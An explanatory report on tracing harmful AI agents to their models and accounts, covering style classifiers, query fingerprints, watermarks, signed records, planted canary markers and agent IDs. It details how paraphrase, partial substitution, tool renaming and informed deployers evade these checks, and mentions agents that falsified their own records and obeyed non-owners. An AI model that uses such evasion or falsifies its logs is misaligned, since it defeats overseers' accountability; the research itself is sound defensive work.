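| Datasets allowed per fine-tuned model | Candidates (C = 89, O = 270, D = 112) | Doubling time |
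|---|---|---|
| One | 30,599 | 0.50 years |
| Up to two | 1,708,919 | 0.36 years |
| Up to three | 63,247,319 | 0.28 years |

Cebrian and colleagues give about 30,000, one million and ten million for the three rows. The last figure looks too low, because any split of the 359 models that gives 30,000 in the top row gives more than ten million in the bottom row.

The formula counts models that could exist. Of the 30,599 candidates in the top row, 30,240 are combinations of a model and a dataset that perhaps nobody has trained. But it leaves out private datasets and counts all the ways of training one model on one dataset as a single candidate. The count is therefore a rough measure of how many new models an attacker could make, but a poor guide to how many models an investigator would need to check after a particular incident.

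The number of candidate models also matters less than how similar they are. In the analysis by Radvand and colleagues, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates requires only a fixed amount of extra text, but halving the average difference between them requires about four times as much text for the same guarantee. Thousands of lightly fine-tuned copies of one open model would therefore be very hard to tell apart, though a text might still be traceable to that family.

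Cebrian and colleagues mention that governments could shorten the list of candidate models by authorising only a handful of large ones for public use. They doubt anyone could enforce this worldwide, and it would end most open AI development.

### Could a computer check them all?

Cebrian and colleagues also estimate the cost of comparing a text with every known model. The models in their data have about 22 trillion parameters (another word for weights) between them, after filling in missing sizes with the average. They assume one arithmetic operation per parameter per token, which they admit is optimistic. A text of 100,000 tokens then takes 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, can do 1.7 × 10¹⁸ a second at its peak, so it would need about 1.3 seconds. (The paper's introduction speaks of minutes, which does not match its own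 calculation.)

Checking 10,000 such texts a day would take Frontier 3.6 hours. Checking everything American adults generate with AI in a year, which the paper estimates at 4.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, would take about 200 years.

The last figure is a good argument against tracing all AI-generated text, but investigating one harmful agent doesn't require that. Even if all 30,599 candidates existed and were of average size, Frontier could compare them with one long text in under two minutes. An investigator is more likely to lack access to the models than computing power. They can't calculate probabilities under a fine-tuned model on a stranger's laptop or a prototype that a company has never released.

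Radvand and colleagues' other test partly addresses cases where the true source may be missing from the list. It compares the text's average with the average expected if a particular known model had written it. If the two are far apart, the investigator can rule that model out. With enough text, this could clear every model on the list and show that the source is something else. But the test protects against false accusations only if the unknown source differs enough from the known model, and a fine-tuned copy might not.

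### Short texts and short lists

A single short message is weak evidence even when the list is complete. In the example with Models A and B, one odd-length string gives odds of only 5 to 3. Cebrian and colleagues note that an investigator may have just one snippet, and that attackers can split an operation into many small pieces so that nobody collects enough. Pooling the pieces would solve this, but only if the investigator has some other reason to believe they all came from one source.

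The gym from the earlier example would suit this kind of attribution much better. Its agent sends one member thirty messages a day, or about 900 a month. If the software firm's invoices show that it was buying from only two suppliers at the time, and both still offer the same models, an investigator has two known candidates and plenty of text. A leaked settings file would also provide most of the prompt. Because the firm switches between suppliers based on price, each model may have written some of the messages, so the investigator would do best to test them in batches by date.

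## How well do fingerprints and watermarks identify a model?

To compare a text's probability under each candidate model, investigators need access to the models' probabilities and, ideally, the prompt. They often have neither, so researchers have developed other ways to identify a model, including fingerprints and watermarks. Fingerprints are patterns in a model's behaviour or weights that distinguish it from other models. Watermarks are signals that a developer or host adds to the output.

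The best published accuracy figures are above 90%, but they mostly come from tests in which the right model was on the list and nobody had rewritten the text. The methods also need different things from the investigator:

| Method | What the investigator needs | What a match can show |
|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | The text, plus many sample texts from each candidate | Which candidate's writing the text most resembles |
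| Query test | A running service to question, plus access to the candidates | Which candidate the service most resembles |
| Descent test | Both models' weights, or one model's training records and access to the other | That one model derives from the other |
| Planted fingerprint | A running service and the secret question | That the service runs the marked model or a descendant |
| Watermark | The text and usually a secret key | That the text carries that key's mark |
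| Signed record | The record and the signer's public key | Who signed it, and that nobody has changed it since |

Query tests and planted fingerprints are no help if the agent has gone and left only its messages.

### Recognising a model's style

A style classifier learns from texts of known origin to identify the source of new ones. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five 2024 chat models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

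Much of the difference was in ordinary word choice. After Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, a classifier trained on the result was still right 88.9% of the time. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". Accuracy levelled off at about 256 tokens, so a longish email would be enough.

Close relatives were much harder to tell apart. With four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

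Models' styles often remained recognisable after rewriting. Accuracy was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the answers and 91.8% after it had translated them into Chinese, but only 58.1% after it had summarised them. However, Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of rewriting. An investigator who doesn't know how somebody rewrote a message can't do that and should expect lower accuracy. The prompts were also mild compared with those of a real agent. One asked four smaller models for plain text without formatting, which reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%. The texts were mostly chat answers, so the figures may not hold for code or tool calls.

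A model can also pick up another model's style in training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. Their classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two models then fell from 96.5% to 59.8%; guessing would give 50%. Text in one model's style may therefore come from another model trained on its output.

The classifier also has no "none of these" option. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and added another model, Phi-4, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An investigator with an incomplete list of models could therefore repeatedly accuse the wrong one, even with a classifier that had scored very well in testing.

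### Questioning a running service

If the agent or the service behind it is still running, an investigator can choose what to ask it. *LLMmap* (2024) was the first tool to do this systematically. It sends eight fixed questions, chosen because models answer them differently, and passes the answers to a classifier. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced the same year, instead takes many answers from two services and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

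Both methods often fail when a deployer adds its own instructions. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested them on 12 models given 18 different system prompts, such as those of a shopping assistant and a medical adviser. Each method had to choose from 27 candidates. LLMmap's first choice was right 36.6% of the time. Model equality testing was right 7.5% of the time, though its designers built it to compare two services, not to pick one model out of 27.

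Li and colleagues' own method, AdaptPrint, identified the correct model 80.6% of the time. It sends the service a question from the service's field. It then gives each candidate model the same question, has it continue the service's answer from partway through, and compares how the service and the candidate respond to a follow-up question. It selects the candidate whose responses are closest to the service's in wording and meaning. AdaptPrint reached 80.6% with three starting questions per service, at a total cost of about four cents. With one starting question, accuracy was between 56% and 66%.

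Questions on the service's own subject also get past filters more easily. A common attack filter blocked four of LLMmap's eight questions. When Li and colleagues tried the eight questions against 18 kinds of assistant, a filter for off-topic requests rejected 133 of the 144 attempts. The same filter rejected only three of AdaptPrint's 54.

Fine-tuning made AdaptPrint less reliable. Li and colleagues tested it on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, with six settings each, and it identified the parent model in 8 of the 12 trials. AdaptPrint can also return no match when the two best candidates score about the same. A stricter cut-off rejects more models that are missing from the candidate list, but it also discards more correct answers.

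AdaptPrint assumes that the same model answers every question. If the gym's software firm switched suppliers between two questions, the method would compare answers from two different models.

An invoice may also name the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 resold models tested with LLMmap, 11 failed an identity check and another three differed substantially from the official version. A deployer could therefore honestly report using GPT-5 when a cheaper model had written the messages. Zhang and colleagues add that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

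### Recognising an agent by its tools

Some services return only the tool call, with no surrounding text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, use the choice of tool as the fingerprint. They give a model a task and several tools that could each do it, such as scheduling a meeting with a choice of three calendars. They run each of 20 such situations 50 times and compare how often the suspect service and a trusted copy of the model it claims to run pick each tool.

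Suppose the trusted copy picks the three calendars 80%, 20% and 0% of the time, and the suspect picks them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The squared differences are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.26. AgentProv combines these sums across the 20 situations. To test whether the total could be due to chance, it pools the answers, shuffles them between the two services 1,000 times and recalculates the total each time. If the real total is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, AgentProv flags the services as behaving differently.

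The test told the two models apart in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 open-weight models, and never found a difference between two samples from the same model. It also told nine commercial OpenAI models apart. It still worked on a set of 12 models when Wang and colleagues replaced the tools' names with random ones.

Its main advantage is that it makes fewer false accusations when a host adds instructions. Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompt of five models, in three ways each, so every reported difference was an error:

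| Method | False accusations in 15 trials |
|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 10 (67%) |
| LLMmap, adapted to compare two services | 3 (20%) |
| AgentProv | 1 (7%) |

For some models, adding a single space as the system prompt made model equality testing report a different model. But fifteen trials are too few to estimate AgentProv's error rate precisely, and the models had at most about 1.7 billion parameters.

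A dishonest host can also hide a substitution by using the genuine model for some requests. AgentProv failed to detect the substitution once the genuine model handled 40% of requests in one experiment and 50% in another.

A full test takes 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar. But an investigator has to give both models the same situations, so the test can't be run on a log of the agent's past actions.

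### Does one model descend from another?

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and rename it, so an investigator may only be able to identify the model family it came from. This is often fairly easy if the weights of both the renamed model and its suspected original are available, because fine-tuning leaves most of their structure in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports that tests comparing weights were effective at distinguishing related from unrelated models among 21 with the same architecture.

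In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate another model's output without copying its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts such students as non-descendants in its tests, so a model can reproduce another's behavior and still be classified as unrelated.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether one model was derived from another that doesn't require the suspect model's weights. A model memorizes examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, and fine-tuned copies keep a trace of this pattern. The test checks whether the suspect model tends to assign higher probability to examples that came later in the original training order. Because developers usually shuffle their training data, a model with no connection to that training run should show no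 such pattern.

The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so detecting it reliably takes many examples. With n examples and a correlation of ρ, the measured correlation lies about ρ√n standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.01 therefore needs about 315,000 examples to give a p-value of 10⁻⁸, meaning an unrelated model would show a correlation at least this strong by chance once in 100 million tests.

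Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, and the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In the three cases with the weakest evidence, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting text. The test also produced strong evidence that the developers of one widely used research model had described its training data incorrectly.

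The same idea can work on text alone, but it takes much more effort from the developer, who must repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. In experiments with very small models, this version failed after fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used. A version without the retraining needed several hundred thousand tokens. Both versions require the original order of the training data, which developers rarely publish.

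Tests that compare only the two models' answers are easier to run but less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parents of 22 models, and the first guess was right for five of them. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that models tend to produce. Given one related and one unrelated pair of models, it scored the related pair higher about 86% of the time.

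These methods are improving. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested its method on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models derived from seven originals by fine-tuning, merging, distillation and other changes. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has since outperformed earlier methods of the same type on that benchmark by making small changes to each question and comparing how two models' answers shift. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of possible parents when the evidence doesn't identify a single one, which reflects the uncertainty better than forcing one choice.

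### Fingerprints planted in the weights

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it to give a secret answer to a secret question. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) calls such fingerprints "invasive" because they change the model, and calls those the model already has "intrinsic". Developers mainly want fingerprints so they can prove that somebody is using a model without permission.

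One early method, Instructional Fingerprinting, trains a model to answer questions made of random strings with a secret random string. A tester sends eight of these questions and declares a match if the model returns the secret string at least once. An unrelated model would almost never do that by chance. But a host can recognise and block such strange questions, and further training may make the model forget the answer.

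*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) replaces the secret answer with a statistical mark that appears when the questions are on a chosen subject. In tests on three models of one to eight billion parameters, all small by commercial standards, this method was harder to notice and survived changes better than Instructional Fingerprinting and another earlier method.

Every copy and most descendants of a marked model will carry the same fingerprint, so a match is good evidence of where the weights came from, but not of who is running them. If the fingerprint is a secret question and answer, it can lose its value as evidence once the developer has used it in a public dispute, because another developer could then train its own model to give the same answer.

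### Watermarks in text

A watermark still works after the service has disappeared, provided that someone turned it on before the text was written. The best-known early design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses a "green list". Before each token, the host's software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens in a way that looks random, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Anyone with the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens without access to the model.

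If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green tokens. For a text with G green tokens, the test calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Take a message of 36 tokens, roughly two sentences, with half the vocabulary green. Chance gives 18 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(½ × ½ × 36) = 3. If the message has 30 green tokens, z is 4, and an unmarked message would score that high only about once in 30,000 times.

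If someone paraphrases the message and the count falls to 22, z is only 1.3, and about one unmarked message in eight would score as high. Very short messages have a similar problem. If 10 of 12 tokens are green, the proportion is the same as 30 out of 36, but about 2% of unmarked messages of that length would reach it by chance.

Green lists change how often the model uses each word, which can reduce the quality of the text. Newer designs, such as Gumbel-max sampling, avoid this. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each possible next token a number R between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "quick" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "fast" has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.7. The values are 0.32 and 0.41, so the software picks "fast". Averaged over all keys, each token still appears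 with its normal probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have high R values, which a detector with the key can measure.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, built on this design. In answers averaging about 150 tokens, across five languages, its detector found the watermark 63.3% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, it produced no more false positives than the theory predicted. It could also find a marked passage of 400 tokens in a document of 12,000, but it did much worse when the 400 tokens were split into five pieces within a document of 8,000.

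Predictable text is a problem for all these designs. When one token has a probability close to 1, the software will pick it whatever its R value, so that token carries almost no signal. Agents produce a lot of predictable text. A tool call may consist mostly of fixed names and brackets, and code also has many places where only one token makes sense.

Paraphrasing weakens watermarks more than it weakened the style classifiers, though the tests are not directly comparable. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for models made up of several specialised parts. After another model paraphrased the texts once, the detector found the watermark in only 34.9% of texts from one tested model and 57.0% from a second, while wrongly flagging up to 1.1% of texts without the watermark. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) raised the detection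 rate for text paraphrased eight times from 24% to 64%, though by then the text was badly degraded.

Open-weight models are also hard to watermark because the mark usually comes from the software that picks the tokens, and anyone who downloads the weights can use different software. A developer can try to train the mark into the weights instead, but Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys it.

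A watermark identifies a key, so a host that uses the same key for all its models learns only that one of them wrote the text. Some watermarks carry a longer message, which could include the model's version. *XMark* (2026) warns that a decoder for such watermarks may extract a message from text that has no watermark, and that researchers have paid little attention to this problem.

### Watermarks in an agent's actions

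Someone harmed by an agent may see only what it did, such as which files it changed. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary text watermarks don't apply to such evidence, and puts a watermark in the order of the agent's actions. When several actions would be reasonable, a secret key influences which one the agent takes.

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, found that an earlier behavioral watermark failed if somebody renamed the tools, so they designed a version that groups tools by meaning. They tested it on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, checking tasks in batches of 20 and allowing 1% false positives. With the original tool names and descriptions, the new version detected 71–84% of the marked batches, while the earlier one detected all of them. After another model rewrote the names and descriptions,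 the new version detected 49–66% and the earlier one 5–17%.

Needing 20 tasks is a serious limitation when an investigator has only one harmful episode. The watermark also changes the agent's choices, which matched those of an unmarked agent only 72–83% of the time. These changes may be harmless when two tools do the same job, but few deployers would want them when the agent handles payments.

### When the mark belongs to somebody else

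A low false-positive rate makes it unlikely that an innocent developer will be blamed by chance, but it doesn't protect them against forgery. Sander and colleagues' million Wikipedia passages, for example, were written by people who were not trying to imitate a watermark. Ji and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that someone can query a watermarked model and learn enough about its green list to produce text that passes as that model's.

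In the designers' own tests, forgers who had seen some marked actions could imitate a simple version of the action watermark every time. Grouping the actions with a secret key reduced their success rate to about 21%, and a stronger setting reduced it to about 1%. But an attacker who strung together sequences copied from the owner's real agent still passed the watermark test 76–98% of the time.

Ji and colleagues do not count plain replay as forgery, since the marked actions came from the owner's agent. This is reasonable for proving ownership, but less so for accountability. If someone copies an agent's steps and repeats them against a new victim, the watermark leads to the original agent. Similarly, someone could use Gemini to write an insulting email and then send it from an agent that runs on another model. The email's watermark would be genuine, but Gemini would not have produced the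 agent's other actions.

Distillation can also transfer a watermark. Sander and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked text produces output with a detectable trace of the watermark. They present this as a way to catch unauthorised copying. In an investigation, however, a match may lead to the teacher when the student wrote the text.

Imitating tool choices seems harder, at least for now. Wang and colleagues instructed smaller OpenAI models to behave like larger ones and showed them examples, but AgentProv still told them apart. Fine-tuning one model on another's tool calls defeated the test only in situations included in the training. An investigator can therefore guard against this by keeping some test situations private.

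### Signed records of origin

A digital signature is much harder to forge. The signer's software uses a private key to calculate a code from the content of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. To forge a signature, an attacker would in practice have to steal the private key. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching records signed this way to images, video and other files.

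However, copying text out of a file or taking a screenshot leaves the signed record behind, so a missing record proves nothing. A signature also shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true. A dishonest reseller could run a cheaper model and sign a record that names GPT-5.

For agents, the record would have to cover actions as well as files. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent produce a public record at every step, with its goal, what it observed, the actions available and the one it chose. An identifier links all the steps in a session. If a host signed these records, an investigator could establish much more from them than from the agent's messages alone, but publishing them could reveal a customer's private business. The host would have to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, because agents in the Hugging Face attack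 falsified some of their own records.

### What developers use and what the law requires

Google marks text from Gemini with a watermark called SynthID, according to Sander and colleagues. SynthID preserves the model's token probabilities, as Gumbel-max does, but picks each token through knockout rounds. Sander and colleagues cite legal requirements to mark AI output as one reason for developing their own watermark.

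The EU AI Act requires developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The mark doesn't have to name the model, so it may not help an investigator narrow down which model produced the output. China's labelling rules go further and require the provider's name or code in a file's metadata.

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to what an investigator needs. It requires large providers to embed their name and the system's name and version in the images, video and audio it generates. But agents mostly produce text, code and tool calls, which this requirement doesn't cover.

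## How can a harmful agent be traced to the account that ran it?

A fingerprint or watermark may identify the model an agent runs on, but that model can have millions of customers. To stop one agent, somebody has to find the account that pays for its model calls.

### What the victim and the host can each see

Because of the observability gap, the gym member can't tell which account is behind the messages, and the host, which can see the account, can't see what its agent does with the model's output. A host running 100,000 sessions at once, each a series of calls that makes up one conversation or task, therefore has very little to search for when it receives a complaint that an agent is harassing somebody. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies found the link only when they compared evidence.

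Investigators can often close this gap with platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods work for a single incident, but argue that they are too slow if agents cause many. They compare the problem to the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The backlog kept growing even though staff processed a record number in 2025.

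### Giving the agent something to read

What an agent reads usually ends up in a call to its model, and therefore in the host's log. Chocron and colleagues use this to trace agents. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim and plants distinctive markers, which the paper calls "canaries":

1. The authority secretly chooses a set of markers and puts them in content that the agent will read.
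2. It notes the time at which the agent reads them.
3. It sends the markers and a narrow time window to each participating host.
4. Each host searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that contain enough of the markers.

The host can then act against the account or pass the result to the authority for legal proceedings. The deployer doesn't have to cooperate, and the host keeps the request secret from them.

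In the gym's case, the authority could reply to one of the messages in the member's name and include an invented complaint number. The agent's software would pass the reply to the model, and the number would appear in the log of one session.

Getting a marker to the agent is easy when the agent accepts replies. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. For example, if an agent is working through a company's servers in order, the authority can plant marked files on servers the agent hasn't reached and set an alert for when the agent opens one. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the markers and the authority fails to trace it, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone else.

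### Exact codes and general properties

A lexical marker is an exact sequence of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, that the host can find with an ordinary text search. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion codes, so an accidental match is very unlikely even among 100,000 sessions.

Any long enough piece of text can also serve as a lexical marker if no other session in the window contains it. If the gym member had already sent an angry reply in her own words, a sentence from it might be enough to find the session, as long as the host still had that day's log.

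However, exact text may change before it reaches the model. A phone agent's speech-recognition software may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it on. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic markers, which can survive rewording because they are properties of the content, such as a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation or the layout of a web page. The host detects them with a classifier trained to recognise each property.

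Many ordinary callers are angry, so a single semantic marker such as anger isn't enough to identify a caller. The authority therefore draws *k* markers at random from a longer list, and the host reports a match if it detects at least *m* of them in a session. A deployer may know the whole list but doesn't know which markers the authority drew.

### How many innocent sessions would match?

Suppose the host requires a session to match all five markers, and each marker appears independently in 10% of ordinary sessions. An innocent session then has a 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, chance of matching. If 100,000 sessions were active in the window, the host should expect one innocent match. If the host requires nine such markers, the expected number falls to 100,000 × 0.1⁹ = 0.0001.

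Requiring all five markers could miss the harmful agent's session, because the agent's software may lose a marker or the classifier may fail to detect one. But requiring fewer would match many more innocent sessions. Under the same assumptions, requiring four would match about 46, and requiring three would match about 856.

Real markers do worse than this because they aren't independent. A web page that looks like an online shop is also likely to have a lot of navigation menus, for instance. Chocron and colleagues measured the actual error rates in three settings, using five semantic markers each time:

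| Setting | Test material | Markers required | Marked items found | Unmarked items matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Synthetic chats of 12 messages, including about 180,000 unmarked ones | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web | Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites: 10,000 for marking and about 200,000 unmarked | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | An agent attempting 15 purpose-built hacking exercises, with 150 unmarked sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

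If these rates held for a window of 100,000 sessions, the host would get 1,500 innocent matches in the conversation setting, 3,600 in the cyber setting and 10,600 in the web setting. The host could use the list of matches to investigate further, but a match would be nowhere near enough to accuse anybody. Innocent matches fall in proportion to the number of sessions, so a narrower window with 2,000 active sessions would produce about 30 in the conversation setting.

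Stricter rules reduce false matches but miss more of the guilty sessions. When the host required six of nine markers, it found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of unmarked ones. For web pages, where it required six of seven, the figures were 76.7% and 0.23%. An authority that can reach the agent twice could also repeat the search with new markers and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the false matches in the two searches were unrelated, 1,500 innocent matches would fall to about 23. However, some sessions probably contain so many common properties that they would keep matching.

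Lexical markers did much better when the deployer wasn't trying to avoid detection. The host recovered every reference code that the researchers put into a conversation, and every random identifier that reached the model in a server's response. On web pages, the best-placed visible codes survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model had first extracted the page's content. So for an ordinary business whose agent has gone wrong, a complaint number in a reply probably works better than five subtle properties.

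When deployers tried to avoid detection, the host still found 94–96% of web pages with semantic markers, 71–93% of marked cyber sessions and 19–83% of marked conversations, depending on how much the deployer knew about the method. Avoiding detection also tended to damage the agent's work, because the markers were part of the information it needed. Even so, a well-informed scammer could escape about four searches out of five.

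The tests have other weaknesses. The marked web and cyber material was longer than the unmarked material, which alone may have made it easier to detect. There were only 150 unmarked cyber sessions, so a single error changes the error rate for those sessions by 0.7 percentage points. The experiments used synthetic chats, archived pages and purpose-built exercises, so they don't show how the method would perform on a commercial host's logs.

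### Agents and people that the method can't reach

Self-hosted models leave no outside log to search. The method also fails if the host is dishonest or working with the deployer, and Chocron and colleagues exclude both cases. It would also fail if the host declined to take part.

How much this matters depends on whether dangerous deployers use hosted models or run their own. Chocron and colleagues argue that even capable attackers often choose hosted models because these models are convenient and powerful. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on roughly thirty targets, and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. The method also covers open-weight models that run on a commercial host. But if hosts routinely traced accounts, some attackers would have a new reason to run their own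 models.

Even a correct match may lead only to an intermediary. If the gym bought its agent from a software firm, the account with the host probably belongs to the firm, and the firm's records are needed to identify the customer the session served. An unofficial reseller of model access would add another step and might keep no useful records.

The account holder also may not have given the harmful instruction. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. Some agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, and in one case study someone impersonated an owner. In such a case, the host would correctly identify the owner's account, even though someone else gave the instruction.

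### Identifiers that agents carry

Planted markers help find an agent that has not identified itself, but agents could instead be made to identify themselves from the start. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information about the instance, or links to that information, including test results, earlier incidents and any agents that created it or that it created. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

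In one example, a shopping agent malfunctions and starts flooding online forums. Each forum could block it, but only on its own site. If the agent had presented the same ID everywhere, the forums could all report it to the host, which could then shut down that one agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that existing login tokens can't serve as this ID because they can't connect an agent's activity on different services, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

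In another example, a criminal's agent creates sub-agents at several hosts to make scam phone calls. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record, and the police follow the links back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the agent through internet addresses too, so the IDs might only save time. The criminal could also choose a host that doesn't issue IDs, unless the phone company refused to connect agents without IDs.

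An ID is useful only if others can check it. An attacker could alter a genuine ID, invent one, or attach somebody else's to their own agent. Digital signatures can prevent much of this, but they don't show that the information in the ID is true.

Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, only 7 of the 30 agents in their index published stable details that a website could use to verify them. Six explicitly presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

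### Signed traffic and registries

The most developed scheme in 2026 is Web Bot Auth. The agent's software signs each request to a website with a private key and includes the web address where the matching public key is published. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can recognise the same sender next time.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes two programmes at Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. One recognises registered bots, and the other supports agents that sign their traffic. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* names Amazon's AgentCore and OpenAI as partners in making Web Bot Auth practical. It also mentions separate schemes from Visa and Mastercard for agents that shop.

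A valid signature does not show who operates an agent or whether the agent is harmless, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the September draft of the standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An agent can abandon one address and start again with another, because the scheme is meant for honest senders who want websites to recognise them. There is also no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The owner can remove it from the published list, but websites may go on accepting it until they refresh their copies.

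The draft expects the agent's provider to hold the signing key. A website that receives abusive signed traffic may therefore learn which platform to contact, but the platform would still have to identify the customer responsible.

Registries could add information about the sender. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, defines a file in which the signer publishes its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry for a new type of company through which agents would do business. It would list each company's owners and public keys, and checking it should take about 100 to 300 milliseconds. This would be very useful if the registered owner were the real one, but owners who register companies under someone else's name have always been a problem for company registers.

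*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found that no single standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The standards were most mature at establishing which program is connecting and weakest at tracing authority through a chain of agents that delegate to one another, which an investigator would need to do in the scam-call example. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) update on technical safeguards said it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

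### Who is behind the account?

All these methods eventually depend on somebody knowing who the customer is. A host that finds the right account can suspend it even if the name on it is false. But a victim who wants compensation needs to identify a real person or company, and a fraudster may have opened the account with a stolen card.

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, a process known as "know your customer". Some firms now sell a version for software, called "know your agent". According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), such a check should establish which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority when it requests an action. Platforms increasingly issue their own agent identifiers, but each uses its own format, so a bank may have to handle many formats.

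The methods establish different things, and an investigation may well need more than one:

| Method | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | Which account's session read the markers | The agent reading them, and an honest host with logs |
| Agent ID | Which instance acted, and who hosts it | The agent presenting a genuine ID |
| Signed traffic | That the holder of a published key signed the request | The sender choosing to sign |
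| Registry | Who has registered as the owner of a key | Accurate registration |
| Customer identity check | Which person or company opened the account | A thorough check by the host |

Planted markers are the only method in the table that works without the deployer's cooperation. The others mostly identify deployers who are willing to be identified, but they are still useful because a business whose agent has malfunctioned usually wants to know.

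### Privacy, anonymity and abuse

To find planted markers, a host has to search the sessions of many people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues reply that the search stays inside the host's systems, covers only a short period, and doesn't show unrelated conversations to the authority. Nobody has to register in advance or reveal their identity to every website. In that respect, the method is less intrusive than permanent IDs, which Chan and colleagues warn could let companies track an agent across the web, much as they track a browser with cookies.

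This reply is fairly convincing for lexical markers, where a computer searches for a random code and normally finds it in only one session. It is weaker for semantic markers. If a search produces 1,500 innocent matches, someone has to examine those sessions or accounts to rule them out, and the customers may never find out because the host keeps the request secret.

Authorities could also misuse the method. Harmless agents can read marked pages too, so a government could plant markers on an opposition website and ask hosts whose agents had visited it. Chocron and colleagues propose that hosts accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep records for auditors. These safeguards work only where the host can refuse an improper request. Chan and colleagues warn that IDs could be misused in the same way, because an overreaching government could force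 a host to reveal the user behind one.

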